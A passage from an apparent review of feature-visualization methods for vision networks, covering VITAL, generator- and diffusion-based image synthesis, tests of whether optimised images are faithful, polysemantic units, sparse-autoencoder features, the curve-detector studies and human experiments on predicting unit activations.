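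The matching loss has no term that maximises the unit. The usual version for classes doesn't use relevance either, and all the layers it matches come before the class scores. The class affects the image only through the choice of photographs, so replacing the network's final class weights with random numbers would leave the image unchanged. The channels in the rest of the network still determine which properties of the photographs the image has to share.

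When Görgün and colleagues added relevance for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed mainly the cap and the colour of its spore print. The version without relevance also showed the rest of the mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between images that people can interpret and images that reflect how the network reaches its decision.

### Why real images help VITAL's scores

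ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 21.3% of the Fourier images, 29.4% of MACO's and 99.9% of VITAL's. Görgün and colleagues also asked a CLIP model, which had no part in making the images, to label them:

| Network behind the images | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
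| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

A network can fail to recognise images optimised for its own class logits because raising one logit doesn't keep the others down. ResNet-50 gave MACO's tiger a probability of 58% for "tiger" and 16% for "apiary", and labelled MACO's Maltese dog a silky terrier. DeepInversion, whose classification error also penalises rival classes, reached 100%. Some of the gap between 21.3% and 99.9% may therefore come from the choice of objective rather than the quality of the images.

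VITAL has a larger advantage in starting with 50 correctly labelled photographs of the class, while the other methods start with only the class's position in the output. An image with the same activations as those photographs should score well whether or not it explains the class logit. FID on ResNet-50's features favours VITAL even more directly, because these features are averages of activations that VITAL has matched.

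The supplement to *VITAL* includes an experiment that shows how closely the images follow the references. Görgün and colleagues added photographs from other classes to the reference set and left ResNet-50 unchanged:

| Photographs from other classes | ResNet-50 gives the intended label | CLIP gives the intended label | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% | 72.7 |
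| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% | 86.7 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% | 113.3 |

CLIP recognised the images less well, but ResNet-50's accuracy hardly changed. When Görgün and colleagues ignored class when choosing reference photographs, the images became incoherent. Photographs from outside the training set worked almost as well as training photographs, and CLIP labelled 61.6% of the resulting images correctly, so the method doesn't depend on the original data.

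One test compared generated images with the 50 photographs that most strongly activated each of 90 units inside ResNet-50. The score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen one of those photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier baseline and 0.26 for MACO. Methods that search for a maximum would normally beat photographs, so the two low scores suggest that these runs were poorly tuned. Those two scores are therefore weak evidence against the Fourier baseline and MACO.

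VITAL's failures are consistent with a loss that ignores position. Görgün and colleagues report an image of a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure, and people had trouble with complicated subjects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners. On ViT-L-32, the images of scorpions and water snakes did not clearly show the animals.

### Searching inside an image generator

A learned prior can supply the arrangement that these statistics leave out. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into a realistic image. They kept both networks fixed and searched for the code that maximised

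a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient passes from the unit to the pixels and on through the generator to the code. If J is the matrix of the generator's derivatives, a small plain gradient step in the code changes the image by ηJJᵀg, ignoring the penalty. This is the same formula as for the Fourier parameterisation, with J in place of A. Unlike the Fourier parameterisation, the generator can produce only the kinds of image it has learned to make.

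This generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Its training rewarded images that matched the original photograph's pixels and activations and that a discriminator couldn't distinguish from real photographs. Activations from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those from a fully connected layer, where each number depends on the whole image, produced coherent objects.

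The images looked best for CaffeNet itself. They also looked good for a network of almost the same design trained to recognise places, but were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a generator trained on one design suits others less well, or that gradients pass less easily through deeper networks. If the first explanation is right, a poor image may result from a mismatch with the generator and be weak evidence about the unit.

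Even when an image is good, it is difficult to separate what the unit contributed from what the generator contributed. Nguyen and colleagues interpret grass in an image for the class "lawn mower" as a sign that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But the generator's training photographs include many lawn mowers on grass, so it may add grass even when the unit's activation doesn't depend on it. Missing features are just as ambiguous. This generator was bad at producing human and animal faces, so the image for a face detector could lack a clear face.

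Nguyen and colleagues ran a random search over settings and chose the ones that produced the best-looking images, which is another way human preferences can affect the result. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

More recent methods use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small denoising steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce an image with a high activation. The prompt is readable, but it restricts the search to images that text can prompt the model to produce. This may be enough for a class such as "lawn mower" but not for a unit that detects a texture without a name.

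### Sampling images instead of seeking a maximum

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in May 2026, argue that one should not look for a single best image at all. They ask how a feature changes the distribution of natural images. If p(x) is the probability of an image and s(x) its activation, they want the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while reaching a chosen average activation. Measuring closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), gives

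q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger β gives a higher average activation.

As a simplified example, suppose a feature responds weakly to tennis courts and strongly to tennis balls. With β = 1:

| Image | Share of photographs | Activation | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 0 | 29.5% |
| Court without a ball | 9% | 2 | 21.8% |
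| Ball | 1% | 5 | 48.7% |

A search for the maximum would show only balls, whereas samples from q also show courts. Zhou and colleagues describe a real feature of this kind. Its low-activation samples had green surfaces and painted lines, and its high-activation samples had a clear tennis ball.

They also argue that a maximum can be untypical in a space with many dimensions. If natural images were pure noise, with 150,528 independent values of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the image with the highest probability density would be blank. Yet every sample would be noisy, with a Euclidean length close to √150,528, or 388. So even a perfect prior would not make the best-scoring image representative. Bladon and Bent's optimised face image, which outscored a photograph of a face, may be untypical in this sense.

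To draw samples, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At each denoising step, the model predicts the finished image, x̂₀. Their method, EnergyDPS, computes the feature's activation on this prediction and moves the noisy image in the direction that raises it:

x_{i−1} ← x′_{i−1} + ζ_i β ∇s(x̂₀)

where x′_{i−1} is the ordinary result of the step and ζ_i sets the size of the correction. The result only approximates q. Exact sampling would need a different correction at every noise level, which no one can compute directly, and EnergyDPS uses this gradient in its place. It also switches the correction off when the activation passes a set limit.

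The features came from a sparse autoencoder variant trained on a middle layer of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the methods to reach similar activations, about 15 to 17, on 100 random features. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.33 for DiffExplainer, an earlier prompt-based method, and 0.42 for a baseline they call MACO. Four people also rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made the images. EnergyDPS averaged about 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the other two averaged about 2.

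The comparison provides little evidence about fixed magnitudes, because Zhou and colleagues describe their MACO baseline as optimising pixels directly, which the published method doesn't do. A diffusion model is also designed to produce high-quality images, whatever the feature. The human ratings are more relevant, but a clear shared concept could also come partly from the diffusion prior.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the prior matters by replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They acknowledge that the images depend on the prior, and that a prior based on natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network uses.

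In another experiment, they found that very different images could give one feature nearly the same high activation. They added a second objective that rewarded similarity to a description of a great white shark, and compared samples in which the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. As the weight on this objective grew, the content of the images changed markedly, so the feature's activation alone could not determine what the image showed.

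## Whether the image shows what the unit responds to

Someone who sees an image full of snouts and concludes that the unit detects snouts has reasoned in three steps:

1. The image strongly activates the unit.
2. What activates the unit most is like what activates it in natural images.
3. Therefore the image shows what the unit detects.

A visualization is faithful to the extent that it shows what the unit responds to in natural images, even if it doesn't look realistic. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes images optimised for the class "llama" that contained diamond-shaped metal fencing, which often appears in photographs of llamas and alpacas. If the classifier treats fencing as evidence for llamas, these images are faithful, and a realistic image of a llama in an open field would have hidden the classifier's reliance on fencing.

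Running the finished image through the network shows whether it strongly activates the unit. It usually does, but not always. In Görgün and colleagues' comparison, images from the Fourier recipe tended to activate units less than the best photographs did. The software can also cause errors. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found that Lucent's copy of GoogLeNet handled one normalisation step differently from the original, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. An image made to activate a unit in that copy may therefore not strongly activate the same unit in the original.

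Most of the dispute concerns the second step. An optimised image can outscore a photograph, as Bladon and Bent's face image did, but part of its score may come from patterns that photographs don't contain.

### Do photographs and visualizations activate the same neurons?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested the second step on an ordinary GoogLeNet. If a visualization of "cat" shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as those photographs do, such as neurons for paws and fur.

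They picked 10 ImageNet classes at random, made 10 visualizations of each, and left out any image the network misclassified. GoogLeNet has 138 layers and sub-layers by their count. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly each one processed two images. This ranks the layer's neurons by activation for each image and compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

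They compared photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and photographs with visualizations of the same class. If the average correlations are r_same, r_diff and r_vis, the normalised similarity is

(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means that visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means that the visualizations resemble them no more than photographs of unrelated things do. For example, if the average correlation with photographs of a class is 0.40 for other photographs of that class, 0.20 for photographs of unrelated things and 0.22 for visualizations, the score is 0.1. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used a sample.

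The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet, meaning that in those layers a visualization of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, activations for photographs of the same unfamiliar thing were much more similar than activations for visualizations and ImageNet photographs were to each other. However, visualizations may be even further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

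The test may exaggerate the difference. GoogLeNet's first convolution has 802,816 values, which is 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions, so the correlation depends on where a pattern appears as well as which pattern it is. Both baselines compare photographs with photographs, which tend to have a subject near the middle and a background behind it. A visualization often has neither, which lowers its similarity even if it shows the right features. Optimisation also aims to leave out background that has no effect on the class score, and this lowers the similarity further. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

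Passing the test wouldn't prove that an image is faithful either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic image of cows on grass would pass, but would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

They tested only class scores, because it is clear what those units should detect. The result may not carry over to channels in the middle of the network, which are visualized more often. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

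### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well a perfect visualization would let a reader predict a unit's activation on other images. They assumed the reader knows exactly which images give the unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Guessing the midpoint of the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that, for many kinds of function, no method of predicting from this information can guarantee a smaller error.

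An "image" with a single pixel is enough to show why. Let x be its brightness, from 0 to 1, and compare two units:

| Brightness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a reader can receive the same pair of images for both. At x = 0.5, however, A gives 0 and B gives 1. Any prediction for that brightness is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and the reader can't even tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum. (The flat stretches mean that B has other maxima and A has other minima, but tilting them slightly would remove these and hardly change the gap.)

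Both functions consist of straight pieces and never decrease. A small neural network can compute either one, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help. Knowing that the function is convex (it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points) helps only a little, and even then nobody can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range.

A strict limit on how fast the activation can change helps. If the slope in the example can't exceed 1, the activation must go from 0 to 1 in a straight line, so the two images determine the whole function. If the slope can reach 2, A and B are both possible again.

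With two pixels, even a linear unit can be ambiguous. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ can both have their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but for the image (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Regularisation can solve this particular problem. Among images of a fixed length, the one that most activates a linear unit is proportional to its filter, so it shows the relative weights.

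These are worst-case results. For nearly every function of the kinds listed, another function has the same extremes but behaves very differently. Training may seldom produce such pairs, a question Geirhos and colleagues leave open. Their measure of error is also strict, because it takes the largest error on any possible input. Someone who correctly predicted a unit's response to every photograph would still fail if their prediction for one strange arrangement of pixels was badly wrong.

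People who read visualizations assume that a unit responds strongly to things that look like the image and less strongly as the resemblance fades. The theorems show that the image alone can't justify this assumption. Geirhos and colleagues found a little evidence, which they call preliminary, that it holds better for simpler units. Across 84 units in GoogLeNet, people tended to interpret a unit better if its gradient changed direction less in the first steps of optimisation (rank correlation −0.36), but the straightness of the whole path had almost no correlation with how well they interpreted it (0.02).

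### Units that respond to several things

The conclusion can be wrong even when the first two steps are right. Unit 55 of GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer responds to cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Zoom In* as a detector for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They don't think these share some subtle property, because the optimised images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct patterns. They call such units polysemantic.

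Suppose the best cat image gives this unit an activation of 10 and the best car image gives 9. Gradient ascent reaches one or the other, depending on where it starts, and a perfect search would always find the cat image. That image would strongly activate the unit and resemble photographs that activate it, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the unit ignores cars.

Running the optimisation several times may not reveal the car. Erhan and colleagues got roughly the same pattern from most of their nine starting points. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* reports that six runs per class gave somewhat different images even with the same starting noise and settings, and treats this variation as useful. But such accidental variation doesn't guarantee that the runs cover everything the unit responds to.

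*Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images together and rewards them for being different. It measures difference with a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ_{x,y} layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images a and b:

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

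Here vec flattens a matrix into one list. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional. The optimiser raises both C and the unit's activation on each image, and raising C lowers the similarities.

In this example, a layer has two channels and two positions:

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Gram matrix | Similarity to image A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
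| A | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | [4, 4; 4, 4] | 1 |
| B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | [4, 4; 4, 4] | 1 |
| C | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | [4, 0; 0, 4] | 0.71 |

Image B has the same pattern as image A in a different place, and the diversity term does not count a change of position as a difference. In image C, the two channels respond in separate places, so it counts as different.

For unit 143 of mixed4a, ordinary optimisation produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had a fur-like texture. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this texture, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The diversity term also produced images of several kinds of ball for unit 9 of mixed5a, and revealed cars for unit 55 of mixed4e.

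The diversity term rewards any difference between the images, including differences that don't affect the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* reports that unrelated details such as eyes can appear. The images can also differ in unnatural ways. The ball detector's images, for example, don't separate into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. Features that all the images share are therefore better evidence about the unit than features that appear in only one.

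Multifaceted visualization takes its variety from photographs. According to *Feature Visualization*, Wei and colleagues recorded the activations of the whole training set, grouped similar ones into clusters, and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues started the optimisation from varied photographs, with limited success. Clusters can separate kinds of ball more naturally, but they may be a weaker guide to how the network will behave on other data. When the optimisation starts from a photograph of a car, a car in the finished image may be left over from that photograph, because Engstrom and colleagues' images from an ordinary network often resembled their starting points.

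### From neurons to sparse-autoencoder features

A diversity term can reveal that a neuron has several meanings, but the neuron still combines them in a single number. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It approximates a layer's activations h as

h ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(h) · d_i

where b is a constant, d_i is the direction that represents feature i, and f_i(h) is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on any given input. Because f_i is a differentiable function of the activations almost everywhere, the usual procedure can optimise an image for a feature instead of a neuron.

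Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of GoogLeNet. Neuron 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty on the number of active features, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. The separation was incomplete and depended on the penalty strength Gorton chose. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic test.

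A larger study a year later, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and annotated about 6,600 features by hand. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field also rated features and ordinary neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

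This is good evidence that features are better targets than neurons, but it doesn't cover optimised images, because the study interpreted features from the photographs and image patches that activated them most. *Concept-SAE* (2025) describes this method as typical of work with sparse autoencoders in vision. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that such examples may not explain features whose activation isn't tied to one place in the image.

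Changing the target from a neuron to a feature also leaves the second step as uncertain as before. An optimised image can still activate the feature through unnatural patterns, and a single maximising image still doesn't show how the feature behaves at moderate activations.

### Treating the image as a hypothesis

Defenders of feature visualization don't usually rely on the optimised image alone. *Zoom In* argues that the image gives evidence of what causes the unit to respond, while photographs show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it responds to anything else. Regularisation weakens the claim about cause, but the two kinds of evidence still have different weaknesses.

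Each can correct the other. For unit 143, photographs supported the revised guess about fur. In the other direction, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* discusses a unit in mixed3b whose activation correlates best with cats, although it seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

Geirhos and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend using visualizations to form ideas rather than confirm them, and always alongside other methods. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly treats sparse-autoencoder features as a source of hypotheses to test.

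Gorton divided each feature's range of activation into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs from all of them, because choosing only the photographs that activate the feature most would repeat the problem with maxima.

Another check is to change the network and see what happens. *SALVE* optimised an image for a feature in ResNet-18 and got the texture of a golf ball. It then weakened or strengthened the classifier weights through which such features act. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on other classes. Photographs of both churches and tower-like petrol pumps activated a "tower" feature, but suppressing it hurt recognition only of the pumps, a difference that even a faithful image of a tower couldn't have shown. *SALVE* suggests that the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass.

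Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, make the effect of a change visible. They raise or lower one sparse-autoencoder feature in a photograph's internal representation, then use a separate decoder to turn the result back into an image. If z is the feature's activation in a patch, d its direction and γ the chosen multiplier, the patch's representation changes from h to

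h + (γ − 1) · z · d

For example, γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution and γ = 2 doubles it. Varying γ can help separate properties that usually occur together, such as whether a bird has a pattern and how dense the pattern is.

They tested several kinds of explanation on 1,000 features. For each feature, GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, saw an explanation and had to choose which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for DINOv3:

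| Explanation of the feature | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| High activation, and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| High and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| High and low activation, and edited images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited images helped with birds but slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Photographs with low activation helped much more and are easy to find. Gu and colleagues didn't test feature visualizations in this comparison, but the result suggests that a single strongly activating image omits useful information about where the unit stops responding.

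### The curve detectors

The most thorough attempt to check a visualization concerns ten neurons in mixed3b. Optimised images for these neurons show curves, at a different orientation for each neuron. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) asked whether the neurons detect curves in photographs, concentrating on unit 379.

The images still showed curves after a diversity term was added. Photographs were then sampled across the whole range of activation. Those with the highest activations contained curves like the one in the visualization, and those with weaker activations contained curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Photographs with activations near zero contained mostly straight lines, and the most negative values before the rectifier came from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

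Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To check this, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight. This gives the activation's exact contribution to the unit's value before the rectifier, because that value is a weighted sum of those activations. They then optimised an image for the contributing neurons, and the result showed that the unit was responding to the curves in the clocks.

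Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. Strong activations almost always went with curves, but they are rare, and the unit responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the unit's average output, and found that clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found faint curves that the labels had missed in many images. Still, the unit may sometimes respond to something else.

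Drawings allowed more control than photographs. Simple curves with the right orientation and curvature raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and fill made little difference, and angles activated the unit more as their corners became rounder. But barely visible changes to a drawing could change the activation by several standard deviations, so even this unit responded less smoothly than a reader of its visualization might assume.

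When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs of curves, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew. They also looked at how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler lines and curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, and their responses to drawn curves approximated those of the original neurons.

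Later work with sparse autoencoders supports the finding. Gorton found features that responded to curves at orientations the neurons had not covered. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, which together covered all angles.

The visualization correctly showed what these neurons respond to, and Cammarata and colleagues write that they understood the basics at first glance. But the full study took months, when they had expected it to take a week. Curves are unusually easy to test, because a program can draw them at any angle and size. For a unit that seems to detect dog heads, *Zoom In* proposes rendering a three-dimensional model from different directions, and acknowledges that such tests take much more effort for complex features.

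## Whether the images help people predict the network

Cammarata and colleagues spent months checking visualizations of the curve detectors, but most people will glance at a visualization, guess what the unit detects, and expect the network to behave accordingly. Researchers can test those expectations by showing people a unit's visualizations and then asking them to predict how the unit will respond to photographs they haven't seen.

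An image is useful for prediction only if people judge the network's behaviour more accurately after seeing it. This is separate from whether the image is realistic (it resembles a photograph) or recognisable (people can name what it shows).

Suppose one unit responds to dogs' eyes and another to dogs' ears. A method with a strong image prior could produce the same convincing dog's head for both, because the prior fills in whatever usually surrounds an eye or an ear. Now take a photograph of a dog and cover part of it:

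| | Activation with eyes covered | Activation with ears covered |
|---|---|---|
| Eye unit | 1 | 9 |
| Ear unit | 9 | 1 |

The dog's head is easy to recognise, but it doesn't help people decide which version of the photograph activates the unit more. A crude pattern of only eyes would be less realistic, but it would lead them to the right answer for the eye unit. Fel and colleagues also warn in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* that a realistic image isn't necessarily an effective explanation.

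*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a simple measure of usefulness:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

People can often guess well with no explanation, so a high score is weak evidence that the images help unless people score lower on the same test without them.

### Choosing between two photographs

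Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units in the middle of a network. Participants saw two photographs, one that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and one from the opposite end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the strongly activating one. To guide them, they had reference images for the channel, either visualizations from the 2017 recipe or photographs from ImageNet.

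Participants predicted the network best with the photographs, which were meant as a simple baseline. In this table, "strongest and weakest" means participants saw nine images that activated the channel as much as possible and nine that activated it as little as possible. The ± figures are two standard errors, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Reference images | Visualizations | Photographs |
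|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, 23 people | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, 23 people | 1 strongest | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Without any reference images, people scored close to 50%, so the visualizations did help. But participants were more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. They did only slightly better on channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. The size of the photographs' advantage is less certain than its direction. The two experiments used different channels, and the score for visualizations fell by ten points between them while the score for photographs hardly changed.

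The test does favour photographs in one way, because the questions are photographs too and people can answer by matching similar pictures. For example, someone who had seen nine of the clock photographs that excite the curve detector would correctly choose a clock over a field of grass, while wrongly believing that the unit detects clocks.

Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to cover how units behave on natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualization usually present its independence from natural images as an advantage. Their reply is a fair defence of the test as a measure of prediction, but it doesn't show that people who saw the photographs knew what caused the activation.

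### Covering part of a photograph

Comments on that paper led the same group to run a second experiment, which tests more directly whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed people two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

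Both copies show the same scene, so people can't tell them apart just by recognising a clock. Olah and colleagues used the example of baseballs and stripes to argue that visualizations separate causes from things that only occur alongside them. If they do, they should help people with this task.

Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, and the two first authors answered the questions in every condition:

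| Reference images | Crowd workers | The two authors |
|---|---|---|
| Visualizations | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| 5 photographs and 4 visualizations | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The abstract gives 68 ± 4% for visualizations. Only the condition without images differed significantly from the others. By the formula above, the visualizations had a utility of about 7 percentage points, the same as photographs.

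Rules that ignore the unit come close to this accuracy. Choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied pixels is right 63% of the time, and so is choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible. People also interpreted the visualizations less consistently than the photographs. Pairs of people who had seen visualizations scored 0.14 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.33 for photographs, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

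Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. People easily predicted one channel, which seems to respond to yellow and black together, but did little better than chance on most channels. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

Each square was 90 pixels wide and covered about 16% of a 224-pixel image, so it may have been too big to cover an eye without also covering much of the face around it. If visualizations are best at showing precise causes, this experiment could have missed some of their advantage. Smaller patches, or patches shaped to fit parts of an object, would test that.

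### Larger and newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. The researchers picked 84 random units from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

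With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and those trained on more data were no easier to predict, and people did worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. Visualizations helped less than photographs for all nine networks. They helped much more on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one, which fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that robust networks give clearer pictures. Photographs were still far more useful on the robust ResNet-50.

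The low scores for visualizations of newer networks may be partly due to the visualization method. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but kept other settings that had been tuned on GoogLeNet. They also knew of no generally accepted method for vision transformers. The visualization method can't explain why photographs did not become more helpful as networks grew.

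The researchers then made the questions slightly harder for two networks, ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it. At the strong end, they replaced the most extreme photographs with ones near the 99th percentile of activation, which still excite the unit more than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with visualizations. This is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' theorems, since knowing a unit's maximum need not reveal how it behaves on other images.

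A more recent experiment casts doubt on these scores. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-photograph task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently by using the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer.

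This changes the comparison between networks. ResNet-50's earlier score was higher than the transformer's (83% versus 80%), but the transformer's was further above its own baseline. It probably doesn't reverse the comparison between photographs and visualizations, because people in Borowski and colleagues' experiment still scored about nine points higher with photographs when they saw a single strongly activating image and couldn't answer by elimination.

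Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without a wrong answer to rule out. In one, people click on the place in a new photograph where they expect a feature to respond. In the other, they describe the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and 377 people passed the quality checks. Some of the results were:

| Network | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
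|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled photographs | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

In the newer study, people predicted the four general-purpose models less accurately than the ordinary classifier of the same size, which supports the older study's finding that better networks aren't automatically easier to interpret. People felt most confident about DINOv2, where their clicks were least accurate, so there is good reason not to substitute confidence for a prediction test.

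The scores show that people can often locate a feature. They don't measure how much the visualizations helped, because every participant saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature responded in them.

### Tests of MACO and VITAL

Fel and colleagues used a version of the covered-photograph task to test MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 for analysis. Each person saw MACO images with or without the transparency mask, images from the Fourier recipe, or no images, and answered 57 questions about VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

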